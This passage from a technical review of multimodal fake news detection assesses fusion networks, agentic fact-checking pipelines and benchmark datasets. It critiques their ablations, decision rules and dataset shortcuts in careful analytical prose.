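On Weibo17, each removal reduced the number of correctly classified test posts by about 22 to 28 out of 942. That suggests the parts are useful, but the four reduced versions differ by at most seven posts, which is too few to rank the parts.

The GossipCop results are weaker still. Removing inverse attention from the local-to-global block made no difference to accuracy, and the largest drop from any removal was 0.008. The complete network scored 0.901 in these tests but 0.923 in the comparison with rivals, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. That 0.022 gap is nearly three times as large as the biggest effect of removing a part. It also affects comparisons with later work. *IMEX-FND* (2026), which describes a network that routes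 each post to different specialised parts, reports an average of 0.908 on GossipCop over ten runs, between MIAN's two scores.

Only the test on Fakeddit separates the two kinds. MIAN's accuracy was 0.843 on mismatched posts ("false connection") and 0.972 on fabricated ones ("manipulated content"), so it did better on the kind that Zhang and colleagues expected to be harder. But the manipulated posts all come from the comments of a single Reddit forum, which may make them easy to recognise.

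MIAN's special design made little difference to either score. Among the other models, LII scored highest on false connections, at 0.840, and HMCAN scored highest on manipulated content, at 0.968. HMCAN is a co-attention network without inverse attention, so a detector evidently doesn't need inverse attention to do well on these manipulated images. MIAN raised fewer false alarms than HMCAN, correctly classifying 92.0% of true posts compared with 77.6%, but LII was close behind at 90.9%.

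### Whether each part finds its intended kind

If the parts of MIAN specialize as intended, removing the within-modality blocks should mainly hurt detection of fabricated posts, and removing inverse attention between text and image should mainly hurt detection of mismatched ones. The Weibo17 results can't be used to test this, because the dataset's posts are labeled only as real or fake.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the removals on Fakeddit and charted the accuracy for each category. They report that removing either sort of component noticeably lowered accuracy on both false connections and manipulated content, and conclude that the modules identify both kinds. But if every removal hurts both kinds, the components are generally useful, and the result doesn't show that each one is responsible for one kind.

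The training gives little reason to expect each module to specialise in one kind of fake news. The network receives one label per post and one penalty for a wrong answer, and it combines all the signals before the classifier. The cross-attention module could therefore learn to recognise a style of manipulated picture, and the text blocks could learn the wording of typical rumours. The modules were designed for different kinds, but the experiments don't show that the trained network works that way.

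### Networks with separate branches

*CroMe* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction as MIAN, between inconsistency within one modality and inconsistency between the two modalities. Other recent networks have more clearly separated branches, but most divide the work differently.

*When Local Semantics Disagree* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one branch for the overall meaning of a post and another for mismatches between text and image. The mismatch branch uses a variant of inverse attention that takes 1 − attention as the weights, without a second softmax. For the three patches in the earlier example, the weights are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, and the result is 46, which is the sum of all the values, 60, minus the output of ordinary attention, 14. The same relationship holds for any number of patches, so this step adds only the unweighted sum of the image's patch values.

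Wang and colleagues' network, DMIL, reached 95.1% on Weibo17 and 95.4% on Weibo21. Removing the mismatch branch lowered these scores by 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points. They give no separate results for fabricated and mismatched posts. DMIL also adjusts its mismatch signals to the topic, which is useful because a conceptual illustration is acceptable in a science story about a quantum link, whereas a photograph of the wrong volcano makes a report of an eruption misleading.

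High mismatch scores can still be hard to interpret. In one example, DMIL correctly rejects a picture of a large London crowd whose caption describes a march against COVID-19 restrictions. The paper partly attributes this to the picture showing a demonstration rather than a celebration, but the caption also describes a demonstration. The European Union flags in the crowd are a better clue to the mismatch.

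In *Multimodal Fake News Detection*, Zhu, Wang and Yu (2025) come closer to testing whether branches specialise, because their network, SDML, has separate outputs for forged images and forged text, each trained on its own label. They took news photographs of people, replaced or edited the faces in some, and had vision-language models write false captions for others. A false caption on a genuine photograph is usually a mismatch, so the text output mostly tests for mismatches, while the image output tests for fabrication. The table gives accuracies in percent.

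| Version of SDML | Forged images | Forged text |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.4 | 93.1 |
| Given no text | 88.1 | |
| Given no image | | 73.8 |
| Without the extra image module | 86.3 | 91.3 |
| Without the extra text module | 87.7 | 91.1 |

The network detected forged images about as well without the text, but its detection of false captions fell by 19 points without the image. This is good evidence that the two tasks need different inputs. The modules are less specialised than the inputs, since removing the extra image module hurt the detection of forged text almost as much as that of forged images, perhaps because both outputs share the same combined vector and train it together.

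Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media*, divide posts by who or what made them. Their network, UMFDet, has three "experts", smaller networks for real posts, human-made fakes and AI-made fakes, and a router that sends each post to one of them. They report that it outperformed specialised detectors on both sorts of fake. They prefer one network to two detectors because nobody knows in advance which sort a new post is, and running both detectors takes more computing. People also find it hard to sort posts. Eight master's students who sorted 600 posts into five categories were right only 40% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

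UMFDet's training includes a target for the cosine similarity between text and image, which is 1 for real posts and −1 for human-made fakes. The target of −1 suits a caption attached to an unrelated picture, but not a hand-retouched photograph under a fitting caption, which is also a human-made fake, or the photograph of Greta Thunberg's arrest in Malmö, which closely matches its false caption. The target of 1 doesn't suit all real news either. *Modality Interactive Mixture-of-Experts for Fake News Detection* (2025) criticises earlier methods for assuming that the text and image of real news always align. The router is another risk because it sends each post to only one expert, even when the post combines a generated picture with a misleading caption.

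The network of Shen and colleagues, GAHR, keeps more of these questions apart. It first makes an overall judgment of whether the news is true. It then gathers evidence from the text, from the image and from the consistency between them, and uses this to correct the first judgment:

final score = overall score + gate × correction

Additional outputs estimate whether AI generated the text and whether it generated the image. To train and test the network, Shen and colleagues built Weibo26, a collection of 15,154 posts. Its posts with generated text include both true and false news, as do its posts with generated images, so a network that treated every generated item as fake would do badly.

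GAHR judged the truth of these posts with an accuracy of 0.910. Without the image it reached 0.888, but without the text it fell to 0.641. Since about 63% of the whole collection is real news, judging from the image alone was hardly better than calling every post real. Recognising generated images was much easier. A version of GAHR given only images reached 0.994, while one given only text reached 0.821 at recognising generated text. The image score applies to six known generators, so it doesn't show how well the network would recognise images from a new one.

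These figures support using separate outputs for how a post was made and whether its news is true. They also suggest that the two tasks can help each other. When Shen and colleagues added the labels for generated content to training, truth judgments improved for all six types of post, especially the fake ones.

Even so, the basic problem with fusion networks remains. GAHR judged a false post to be real when its picture had been generated to fit the story, which was that a ceramics and glass museum in the Chinese city of Zibo had officially authorised a popular photo spot. It also rejected a true, AI-written report about stolen taps in Japan. The highlighted words, such as "thefts" and "brass", don't show whether it did so because AI had written the text or because of some other feature of the post. A separate output for generated images could warn an editor about the museum picture, but only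 evidence about the museum could show that the story was false.

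## Combining separate checks into one verdict

A fusion network mixes its signals before classifying a post, so an editor who sees the label "fake" can't tell which part of the post failed. The alternative is to run separate tests and combine their results only at the end.

### A decision table

Two questions settle most cases: whether someone generated the image or altered what it shows, and whether the image fits its claimed context. A photograph fits if the text is right about who and what it shows, and where and when it was taken. A generated picture only has to show what the text describes.

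| Generated or altered? | Fits its claimed context? | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fabricated, unless the post openly presents the picture as an illustration | The picture offers evidence that no camera recorded, even if the event happened |
| Yes | No | Mismatched, with a fake image | Correcting one fault leaves the other |
| Yes | Unknown | Fake image, context unverified | The picture proves nothing, but the event may have happened |
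| No | Yes | No fault found in the image | An honest photograph can accompany a false story |
| No | No | Mismatched | The photograph is real, but the text misdescribes it |
| No | Unknown | Origin unknown | A recycled photograph passes every test of its pixels |
| Unknown | Yes | Context confirmed, image unconfirmed | A retouched copy can carry the right date and place, so someone should compare it with the original |
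| Unknown | No | Mismatched | The text is wrong about the image whether or not anyone altered it |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unverified | Finding no fault doesn't show that there is none |

The table doesn't cover claims that don't depend on the image, such as the quotation from an Interpol director in the Thunberg post. Those claims need a separate check. If evidence refutes the post's main claim, the post is false whichever row of the table applies.

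Answering "no" to the question about alteration takes positive evidence, such as the original file or an earlier copy from a reliable publisher. The absence of a flag from a detector is rarely enough. The best vision-language model in the tests on circulating fakes caught 60.0% of them and wrongly flagged 1.6% of real images. If half the images being checked are generated, an image that model doesn't flag still has a 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.984), or about 29%, chance of being generated, so the right entry is still "unknown".

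*D-SECURE* (Amarasinghe, Singh and Singh, 2026) applies similar rules automatically. It first runs DEFAME, a fact-checking program that searches the web by text and by image, and then HAMMER, a detector of small edits to news pictures and captions. If DEFAME refutes the post, the verdict is "refuted", and HAMMER only helps explain why. If DEFAME supports the post but HAMMER finds an edit, the verdict is "locally manipulated but globally supported". That verdict would suit the AI-sharpened picture of the Minneapolis shooting, which showed a real event with false details. If DEFAME finds too little evidence and HAMMER finds an edit, the verdict is "manipulated but unverifiable".

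D-SECURE's rules treat a refutation from DEFAME as final because, in preliminary tests, DEFAME never refuted an unmanipulated item, though it often missed subtle edits. After applying the rules, D-SECURE passes everything to a language model, which chooses its own verdict from the same list. This makes the output easier to read, but it also lets the model override a rule meant to keep two questions separate.

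### When a detector's verdict becomes evidence

Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026), in *Fact or Fake?*, tested what happens when the checks are not kept separate. They compared five forensic detectors, a fact-checking system that searches for evidence, and the same system with a detector's verdict added.

The fact-checking system investigates the text and the image separately. A vision-language model chooses between tools such as web search, image analysis and date checks. Monte Carlo tree search guides these choices by trying out sequences of steps and returning most often to the promising ones. The search ends early if the evidence is strong and the investigation was varied and coherent. Two models then debate the findings, one assuming that the post is false and the other that it is true. An argument that only reuses old evidence counts for less. A third model reads the debate and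 gives the verdict.

For every post, the combined version adds the detector's verdict ("real" or "fake") and confidence to the evidence at the start of the search and again in the debate. Sagar and colleagues don't say which of the five detectors supplied the verdict.

They used two test sets, MMFakeBench and DGM4. The second contains news items with manipulated faces or captions.

| Method | MMFakeBench accuracy | MMFakeBench F1 | DGM4 accuracy | DGM4 F1 |
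|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAMNet | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| BNext-M | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| NPR | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| FatFormer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| ProDet | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fact-checking system with a detector | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Fact-checking system alone | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

No detector did well by itself, and adding one made the fact-checking system worse on both datasets. On DGM4, though, the system was already poor without a detector, with only 55% of its answers right, and adding one made it only slightly worse.

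The detectors' own scores on MMFakeBench may not be comparable with the last two rows, because FatFormer's listed recall and accuracy seem inconsistent. Its recall of 0.53 appears to be an average of its recall on fake and on genuine posts, so the two rates add up to 1.06. Since 70% of the posts in MMFakeBench are fake, FatFormer's accuracy would be highest if it caught every fake and cleared 6% of the genuine posts. That accuracy would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.06, or about 0.72, but the listed accuracy is 0.79. The researchers may have scored the detectors on whether the image was altered, or on a different sample.

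Sagar and colleagues attribute the drop to a confusion between "authentic" and "true". The photograph of Thunberg's arrest in Malmö is authentic, so a detector should label it real. But if a fact-checking system takes that label as support for the whole post, it becomes more likely to accept the false claim that the arrest happened in Rome.

This explains why the combined system missed more fakes, but not why it also rejected more genuine posts. Most likely the detector wrongly flagged some authentic images, and the debate repeated the mistake.

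The failure that the paper describes at most length involved a news photograph in which someone had swapped a face, accompanied by factually correct text. The detector called the image real so confidently that the system cut short its examination of the picture, and both debaters cited the detector. The failure began with a wrong result about the image's authenticity, not with confusion between authenticity and truth.

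### How much the result proves

Sagar and colleagues conclude that pixel-level signals don't reliably help to verify posts. Their result can be read more narrowly, because the five detectors date from 2020 to 2024 and none was right more than 51% of the time on DGM4, so whichever one the system used there added little but noise. Also, only a minority of the fakes in MMFakeBench have altered pixels for a detector to find. This is a weaker reason for a narrow reading, since most images on social networks are probably unaltered too, and a method that hurts verification on such posts would also hurt it in practice.

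The lack of an "unknown" option matters more. The detector gave the system a verdict of "real" or "fake" for every post, even those it was not equipped to judge. Under the decision table, most of those "real" verdicts would have become "unknown", and none would have counted in favour of a caption.

The paper recommends treating a detector's output as an optional hint, but the combined system already treated it as one piece of evidence among many, and its scores still fell. It would be more useful to restrict what the hint can support, so that "real" could count as evidence about the file but never about where or when the event took place. Sagar and colleagues didn't test this restriction, or a system that passed on only the detector's positive flags. Their result is good evidence against merging answers carelessly, but it doesn't show that forensic evidence is useless.

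Other researchers still expect manipulation to be a useful signal if a program interprets it. *Harmful Visual Content Manipulation Matters in Misinformation Detection Under Multimedia Scenarios* (2026) proposes a detector that estimates whether someone manipulated the visual content and whether the intention was harmful, so a harmless edit needn't count against the post.

### Settling conflicts between detectors

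Forensic detectors also give conflicting results. A program trained to find swapped faces may flag a landscape with high confidence, and a detector of generated images may miss a forged detail in a photograph. *Dissecting Agentic Forensics* (Li, Bongini and colleagues, 2026) studies how a language model can choose which detectors to rely on.

Seven detectors ran on every image. Each had a "tool card" that briefly described the manipulations the detector can find and how to read its score. For each detector, a vision-language model acting as an auditor looked at the image and the card, and discarded the output if the detector didn't apply or its signal made no sense. A judge then weighed the remaining reports, with instructions to look for conflicts and remember that detectors can raise false alarms.

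The table shows results on 100 manipulated and 100 authentic images from sources that none of the detectors had trained on.

| How the reports were combined | Manipulated images caught | Authentic images cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, no language model | 100% | 7% |
| Auditors and judge, GPT-4o | 99% | 28% |
| Auditors and judge, Gemma 4 | 95% | 47% |
| Gemma 4 auditors, GPT-5 judge | 86% | 82% |

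The fixed rule flags an image if any detector's score passes the threshold, so false alarms add up. Seven independent detectors that each wrongly flagged 32% of authentic images would together flag 93% of them, the rate observed here. Separate auditors cleared 10 percentage points more of the authentic images than a single Gemma call that did both jobs. The instructions about conflicts and false alarms added 8 points, and replacing the judge with GPT-5 added 35.

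Li and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters most. They may be right, but the judge also receives the image, and they didn't test GPT-5 with the image and no detectors. Some of its advantage could come from recognising authentic photographs without the detectors. In support of this, the GPT-5 judge named a suitable detector for 72% of the manipulated images, slightly fewer than the 74% for Gemma.

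Even the best version isn't accurate enough to use alone at scale. If 100 of 10,000 images were manipulated, it would catch 86 but wrongly flag about 1,780 others, so fewer than one in 20 flagged images would be manipulated. It also doesn't analyze captions, so its verdict can fill only the "generated or altered" column.

### The order of the checks

A system that examines text, image and context needs an order for its checks and a rule for when to stop. MMD-Agent always starts with the text. Liu and colleagues also tried its fixed sequence with three specialised detectors in place of a vision-language model. This version reached an F1 of only 22.5% at sorting posts into genuine ones and three kinds of fake, compared with 61.6% for MMD-Agent with GPT-4V. A sensible order is evidently not enough if each detector generalises badly.

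The order of the checks has a large effect, since an early mistake can cause errors in later ones. *T²Agent* (2025) reports that MMD-Agent with GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.614 in its usual order, 0.480 when it checked the image first, and 0.448 when it first checked whether the text and image matched.

T²Agent, the system that the paper introduces, has no fixed order. It makes a subtask of each possible source of falsehood, estimates which is most likely, and uses tree search to divide its effort among them. Once it is confident that one part of the post is genuine, it moves on to the others. If a check reports a fake with high confidence, it stops and rejects the post. Otherwise it combines the answers:

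P(real) = [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)]^(1/n)

Here pᵢ is the estimated probability that check i has found a fake. T²Agent compares P(real) with each pᵢ and chooses the answer with the highest value.

The formula takes the nth root of the product of the scores, which gives their geometric mean and makes it easier for a post to pass than the plain product would. The paper describes the checks as independent, in which case the plain product is the probability that a post passes all of them. The difference matters in one of the failures the paper reports, where the caption said that Andy Murray was returning a ball to Yen-Hsun Lu but the picture showed a player holding a trophy. T²Agent classified the text as true, the image as genuine and the two as consistent, with scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. If these scores are its confidence in each answer, the formula gives 0.384^(1/3), or 0.73, for "real"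 against 0.4 for a mismatch, and the post passes. The plain product is 0.384, which is below 0.4, so using it would have changed the verdict to a mismatch.

Dropping the root would cause a different error, because several weak suspicions would combine into a strong one. Five checks that each put the probability of a fake at 0.4 would leave only 0.08 for "real". A builder has to choose between these errors, ideally by testing both rules on genuine posts.

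Stopping at the first confident "fake" result also means that the system records only one fault when a post has both a generated picture and a false caption. Stopping early is still efficient if the only aim is to reject the post.

### One model with several questions

Yan, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST-VL*, argue against chains of separate modules. On seven test sets, MMD-Agent averaged 56.1% accuracy, and LRQ-FACT, which has language models write and answer questions about the post, averaged 66.6%. GPT-4o on its own averaged 76.2%. Yan and colleagues suggest that the modules reach conflicting conclusions, which confuse the final decision, but they don't test this explanation.

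The TRUST-VL model learned from about 198,000 worked examples covering false text, altered images and mismatched pairs. For every post, it first describes the text and the image, then reasons about one kind of falsehood. A question specific to that kind also guides which details the model extracts from the image. Without this question-guided extraction, its accuracy on manipulated faces fell from 88.5% to 72.8%.

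TRUST-VL averaged 86.2%, but four of the seven test sets come from the same collections as its training examples. On the other three, it beat the best rival by 1.25, 5.25 and 1.25 percentage points. Each of those sets has 400 posts, so a lead of 1.25 points is five posts. Its training on altered images focused on faces, and Yan and colleagues leave other altered objects to future work.

A smaller experiment gives better support for joint training. With 60,000 examples each, models trained on one kind of falsehood did poorly on the other two, while a model trained on a mixture did well on all three. A jointly trained model can still give separate answers about the pixels and the caption, as long as the system records both.

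Xu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *MDAM³*, combine specialised detectors with evidence from the web and use a vision-language model to explain the result. According to *The Paradigm Shift* (2026), a survey of such models, this approach performed significantly better than prompting a model directly. But MDAM³ lists AI-generated content as a form of deception, so a true story with an openly AI-generated illustration could be wrongly classed as deceptive.

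### Judging the scene and showing the evidence

Wang and colleagues, who label images by whether the depicted scene is factual, built a program called EviScene to make that judgment. It receives an image without a caption, decides what needs checking, searches the web by text or image, and reads the pages it finds. It often then re-examines the image using what it has learned. For instance, if a search identifies a building, the program can check whether the image shows it open to visitors while it was still under construction. EviScene can take up to 24 such actions and can't consult fact-checking websites.

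EviScene reached a balanced accuracy of 79.05% on the 1,527 test images of EviLens, the data set built for this task. Wang and colleagues also checked whether its explanations gave sufficient grounds for the decisive fact. The verdict was right and the evidence sufficient in only 52.26% of cases, so about a third of EviScene's correct verdicts lacked adequate support.

The comparison with models that judged the image directly, without any tools, is revealing.

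| Model | Balanced accuracy | Right, with sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, direct | 75.87% | 3.67% |
| GPT-5.5, investigating with EviScene's tools | 78.13% | 50.49% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, direct | 65.70% | 1.70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, investigating with the same tools | 72.34% | 42.89% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after further training (EviScene) | 79.05% | 52.26% |

Investigating raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by barely two points, but it turned mostly unsupported guesses into verdicts that an editor could often check. Web search contributed the most. Without it, the share of EviScene's verdicts that were both right and well supported fell to 35.89%.

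Gemini 3.7 Flash graded the explanations using reference material that the systems didn't have. The same model had helped to train EviScene by identifying its mistakes and reviewing the corrections, so its grades may have been biased towards the kind of explanation it had already approved.

EviScene can't replace a check of the caption. The photograph of Thunberg's arrest shows something that happened, so "supported" would be the right verdict on the image even though the post about Rome is false. In the decision table, EviScene's answer helps most with generated pictures, because a "fabricated" verdict doesn't establish whether the event took place.

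### The cost of searching

A forensic detector runs once on each image, while a search-based system may call a large model dozens of times. *T²Agent* reports the cost of its tests on MMFakeBench at 2025 prices.

| Model | MMD-Agent | T²Agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | F1 0.614, $344 | F1 0.759, $1,637 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | F1 0.398, $9.50 | F1 0.568, $76 |

If these sums cover the 1,000 posts in the main test, T²Agent with GPT-4o cost about $1.64 a post. Although that is cheap compared with a fact-checker's time, it is expensive for a platform with millions of posts a day. With the small model, T²Agent came within 0.05 of the F1 that MMD-Agent reached with GPT-4o, for less than a quarter of the price.

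Much of the saving has to come from searching less often. A watermark check and a reverse image search are quick, and either can settle one column of the decision table. A longer search is worth running when the missing answer would change what the platform does. If an earlier copy has already shown that a photograph's date is false, further analysis of its pixels won't clear the post. If the photograph looks genuine but nobody knows where it came from, searching for its source can still change the verdict.

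## Choosing data to train and test on

A detector learns whatever separates the fake posts in its training data from the genuine ones. That may be a real sign of falsehood or a shortcut, such as the writing style of the website that supplied the fakes. Test posts from the same collection usually contain the same shortcut, so a high score on them doesn't show which one the detector has learned.

Six datasets come up repeatedly in research on multimodal fake news: Fakeddit, Weibo17, GossipCop, DGM4, MMFakeBench and MiRAGeNews. The first three contain material that people posted or published, while researchers constructed most of the fakes in the other three.

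| Data set | Size | Kinds of fake | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakeddit (2019) | 1,063,106 posts, 682,996 of them with text and image | Edited images, visible mismatches, satire, bot-written posts | True or fake, plus three-way and six-way labels, all assigned by forum |
| Weibo17 (2017) | About 9,500 posts, half of them fake | Mixed, in unknown shares | True or fake |
| GossipCop (2018) | About 22,000 stories, a quarter of them fake; fewer have usable images | Mixed, in unknown shares | True or fake |
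| DGM4 (2023) | 230,000 pairs, 66% of them fake | Of the fakes, 59% have an edited face, 19% a changed text and 21% both | True or fake, type of edit, location of edit |
| MMFakeBench (2024) | 11,000 pairs, 70% of them fake | Of all pairs, 30% textual, 10% visual and 30% cross-modal distortion | Four classes with 12 subtypes of fake |
| MiRAGeNews (2024) | About 15,000 pairs | Generated image with generated caption | Real or fake |

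### Fakeddit: labels by forum

Nakamura and colleagues collected posts from 2008 to 2019 on 22 Reddit forums and labeled each post according to its forum. Little of the material is fake news in the usual sense. The "false connection" class comes from four forums devoted to misleading thumbnails, confusing camera angles, faces that people see in objects, and joke captions for historical pictures.

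The "manipulated content" class consists of comments from photoshopbattles, where amateur and professional artists regularly hold image-editing contests, according to *The PS-Battles Dataset* (2018). The usual aim is therefore to entertain other members. Liu and colleagues wanted edited images that conflict with the facts, so ten volunteers picked 550 from 7,693 samples of this class.

A detector can take a shortcut by recognising which forum a post came from. A comment under a contest entry, such as "three corgis larping at the beach", doesn't read like a headline from a news forum. Nakamura and colleagues deleted some giveaway words, including "PsBattle", but a network given only the text still separated true from fake posts with 86.4% accuracy. Adding the image raised this to 89.1%. When sorting posts into six classes, their best network misclassified 3.3% of manipulated content, compared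 with 17.8% of false connections and 55.7% of bot-written posts.

The cleaning also removed every number from the titles. One title, for example, now ends with "circa". Fakeddit therefore can't be used to test whether a detector notices a wrong year.

### Weibo17 and GossipCop: true or false only

Weibo17 takes its fake posts from the Chinese platform's own rumour-debunking service and its genuine ones from posts that the news agency Xinhua had verified. GossipCop is named after a website that checked celebrity news. Because that site mostly covered false stories, the data set takes many of its genuine ones from the entertainment site E! Online.

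In both collections, the genuine and fake stories come from different sources, so a detector can score well by learning how each source chooses and words its stories. A program that labeled every GossipCop story genuine would also be right about three times in four.

Neither data set records why a post is false. A fake Weibo post could have a retouched picture, a recycled photograph or an invented story with a suitable illustration, and all three get the same label. Sorting a random sample of 300 fakes by hand would be enough to estimate roughly how common each kind is. The Weibo17 posts date from before 2017, so they won't include pictures from recent image generators.

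### DGM4: edited faces and edited captions

Shao, Wu and Liu (2023), in *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation*, started with photographs and captions of people in the news from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post. They changed them in four ways:

- A face swap replaces the largest face in the photograph with a random face from another collection (66,722 pairs).
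- A face edit reverses the person's expression, for example from a smile to anger (56,411 pairs).
- A text swap replaces the caption with a real caption about the same person from another story (43,546 pairs).
- A text edit replaces emotional words with words of the opposite sentiment (18,588 pairs).

Some pairs count twice, because 32,693 have both an altered face and a changed text.

The DGM4 labels record the location of each edit, including the box around the face and the words that changed, but they don't match the division between fabricated and mismatched posts. After a face swap, the caption usually still names the original person, so the post is both fabricated and mismatched. A post with an edited face and a neutral caption is fabricated. A text swap pairs an unedited photograph with a caption from another occasion, so the post is mismatched.

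These text swaps are also easier to detect than the mismatches in NewsCLIPpings. Shao and colleagues accepted a new caption only if its meaning was far from the original's, whereas NewsCLIPpings favoured convincing pairs.

A detector can also learn the traces of particular editing programs, since just two programs made all the face swaps and two others made all the face edits. Random compression, blurring and similar changes to half the data make these traces harder to learn but don't remove the problem. The edits are also all local. *DGM4+* (2025) points out that none of the four types changes the whole scene, the way a forger would by placing a real person in front of an impossible background.

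In *Beyond Artificial Misalignment*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that DGM4's edits make the text and image disagree, while real forgers try to keep them consistent. Their data set, SAMM, has 260,970 image-text pairs, about 111,000 of them unaltered. When they swap in another celebrity's face, a language model puts that celebrity's name in the caption, and when they change an expression, the caption changes to match.

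This makes SAMM a better source of fabricated posts, but it also makes it easier for a detector to take another shortcut and judge posts by their images alone. In DGM4, 19% of the fakes have an untouched photograph. In SAMM, every fake has an edited face, and the edits come from the same four programs, so a detector could in principle find all the fakes without using the captions. *The Coherence Trap* (2025) describes a larger set of 441,423 samples, in which AI models wrote plausible text for manipulated images. It includes invented text as a separate type of manipulation.

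### MMFakeBench: three kinds of fake from many sources

MMFakeBench covers more kinds of fake than the other constructed sets because Liu and colleagues assembled it from existing collections and added generated material.

| Class | Pairs | Where the material comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Textual distortion | 3,300 | Rumours from PolitiFact and GossipCop, altered Wikipedia sentences, and rumours written by ChatGPT, each with a generated picture or a closely related news photograph |
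| Visual distortion | 1,100 | 550 edited images from Fakeddit and 550 images generated with Midjourney |
| Cross-modal distortion | 3,300 | Mismatches from NewsCLIPpings, sentiment edits from DGM4, and edited captions or images of everyday scenes |
| Real | 3,300 | Equal numbers from four newspapers and broadcasters, Fakeddit, and MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs |

The real class uses only some of the sources that supplied the fakes. It contains no Wikipedia sentences and no text from PolitiFact or GossipCop, so a detector can treat anything in those styles as fake. It also contains no generated images, so a forensic detector is never penalized for flagging a generated image used as an honest illustration.

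The categories are hard for people to apply. When 80 participants tried to name the source of the falsehood, or say that there was none, they were right only 37.9% of the time. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the fakes are realistic. The low score may also mean that people who sense something wrong can't tell which of the three categories applies, especially when a false rumour comes with an old photograph.

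Liu and colleagues divided MMFakeBench into 1,000 pairs for tuning a system and 10,000 for testing it, with none for training. A system trained on part of MMFakeBench should therefore score higher than it would without that training.

### MiRAGeNews: everything generated

Every fake in MiRAGeNews is fabricated, with both the picture and the caption generated by AI, so the set can't measure how well a detector finds mismatches. It also has no true reports with generated pictures, so a detector can succeed by labeling everything generated as false.

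In *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, Sharma and Patil (2026) measured how much detectors rely on text and images. They converted both to vectors with pretrained models, trained simple classifiers on the vectors, and then withheld either the text or the image at test time. On MiRAGeNews, accuracy fell by an average of 26.6 percentage points without the image and 8.5 without the text. On MMFakeBench, it fell by 10.0 and 5.3 points, respectively. Sharma and Patil count 15,000 pairs in MiRAGeNews, while Shen and Wang's table lists "12k+", perhaps because the two counts cover different parts of the data.

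Sharma and Patil also trained classifiers on one data set and tested them on another. Those trained on MiRAGeNews averaged only 55.4% accuracy on MMFakeBench, where calling every post fake would score about 70%. Those trained on MMFakeBench averaged 57.8% on MiRAGeNews. Across all six transfers among these two data sets and a third, VLDBench, precision averaged over the real and fake classes fell by 8 to 36 points. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since a classifier trained only on generated news can't learn what a swapped caption looks like. But classifiers that had learned general signs of falsehood would have kept more of their accuracy.

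### Collections of real claims

VeriTaS is the largest of the recent collections based on fact-checkers' work. *VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program gathers published fact-checks, recovers the original posts, rewrites their claims clearly and converts the verdicts to a common scale. The collection has 25,000 claims in 54 languages, 1,000 for each quarter from the start of 2020 to March 2026. Some claims come with images or videos, and others are text only. The researchers have promised to keep adding quarters until at least the end of 2028.

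Its labels are close to what a comparison of fabricated and mismatched posts needs. Each image or video has one score for authenticity and another for whether the post puts it in the right context. The claim has scores for whether it is true and whether it leaves out something important. All scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning the evidence is inconclusive. The overall score is the lowest of these, excluding authenticity, so a post isn't marked down for using an AI-generated picture if it describes the picture honestly.

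Of the 12,019 labelled images and videos in VeriTaS, 30% are inauthentic and 22% uncertain, while 48% appear in the wrong context. Rothermel and colleagues balanced the collection, so these shares don't reflect what circulates online. Only about 0.3% of the fact-checks they gathered yielded a true claim, so they had language models correct false claims and kept the original pictures. Nearly all the true claims in the dataset are such corrections, and only 147 are original.

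This could create a new shortcut if the corrections have a recognisable style. Rothermel and colleagues tested whether two models relied on such a shortcut. GPT-5.2 had a smaller average error on corrected claims than on original true ones, but classified fewer of the corrected claims correctly. Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on both. They found no strong evidence of a shortcut, but warn that a model trained on the data might learn one.

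The table shows results for claims from the first quarter of 2026. The error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and correct overall scores. Answering 0 every time would give an error of about 1, and reversing every verdict would give 4.

| Model | Error without web search | Error with web search | Accuracy with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.453 | 0.183 | 89.6% |
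| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.632 | 0.275 | 90.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 0.887 | 0.318 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.701 | 0.353 | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.943 | 0.863 | 50.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash was right slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.6, but its mistakes were further from the correct score. Many models were also too suspicious of sound claims. With web search, GPT-5.2 had an error of 0.544 on sound claims and 0.166 on faulty ones. Running Claude Opus 4.6 inside DEFAME, the fact-checking program that D-SECURE also uses, raised the model's error from 0.183 to 0.282.

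Rothermel and colleagues break these results down by medium, language and verdict, but not by kind of fake. They report that Claude Opus 4.6 did better on claims with images (0.134) than on claims with videos (0.210), but not whether it detected altered images more easily than recycled ones. The labels would allow that comparison, although the authenticity label is less reliable than the context label. Human annotators agreed with the authenticity label on 72.8% of the items they checked, compared with 91.3% for context. Typical disagreements involved staged scenes and screenshots that contain a fake picture.

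XFacta and AVerImaTeC are much smaller. XFacta has about 2,400 posts from X, roughly half of them true and half false. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, its labels come from crowdsourcing rather than professional fact-checkers. Its makers planned to keep updating it, but Rothermel and colleagues found that they hadn't done so for more than eight months.

AVerImaTeC contains about 1,300 claims from fact-checking articles, with explanations of the verdicts. Both sets use four verdict classes rather than separate labels for the image and its context. AVerImaTeC also has only 17 "supported" claims, too few to measure how often a detector would wrongly flag honest posts, because a single mistake changes the measured false positive rate by almost six percentage points.

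### Constructed or collected

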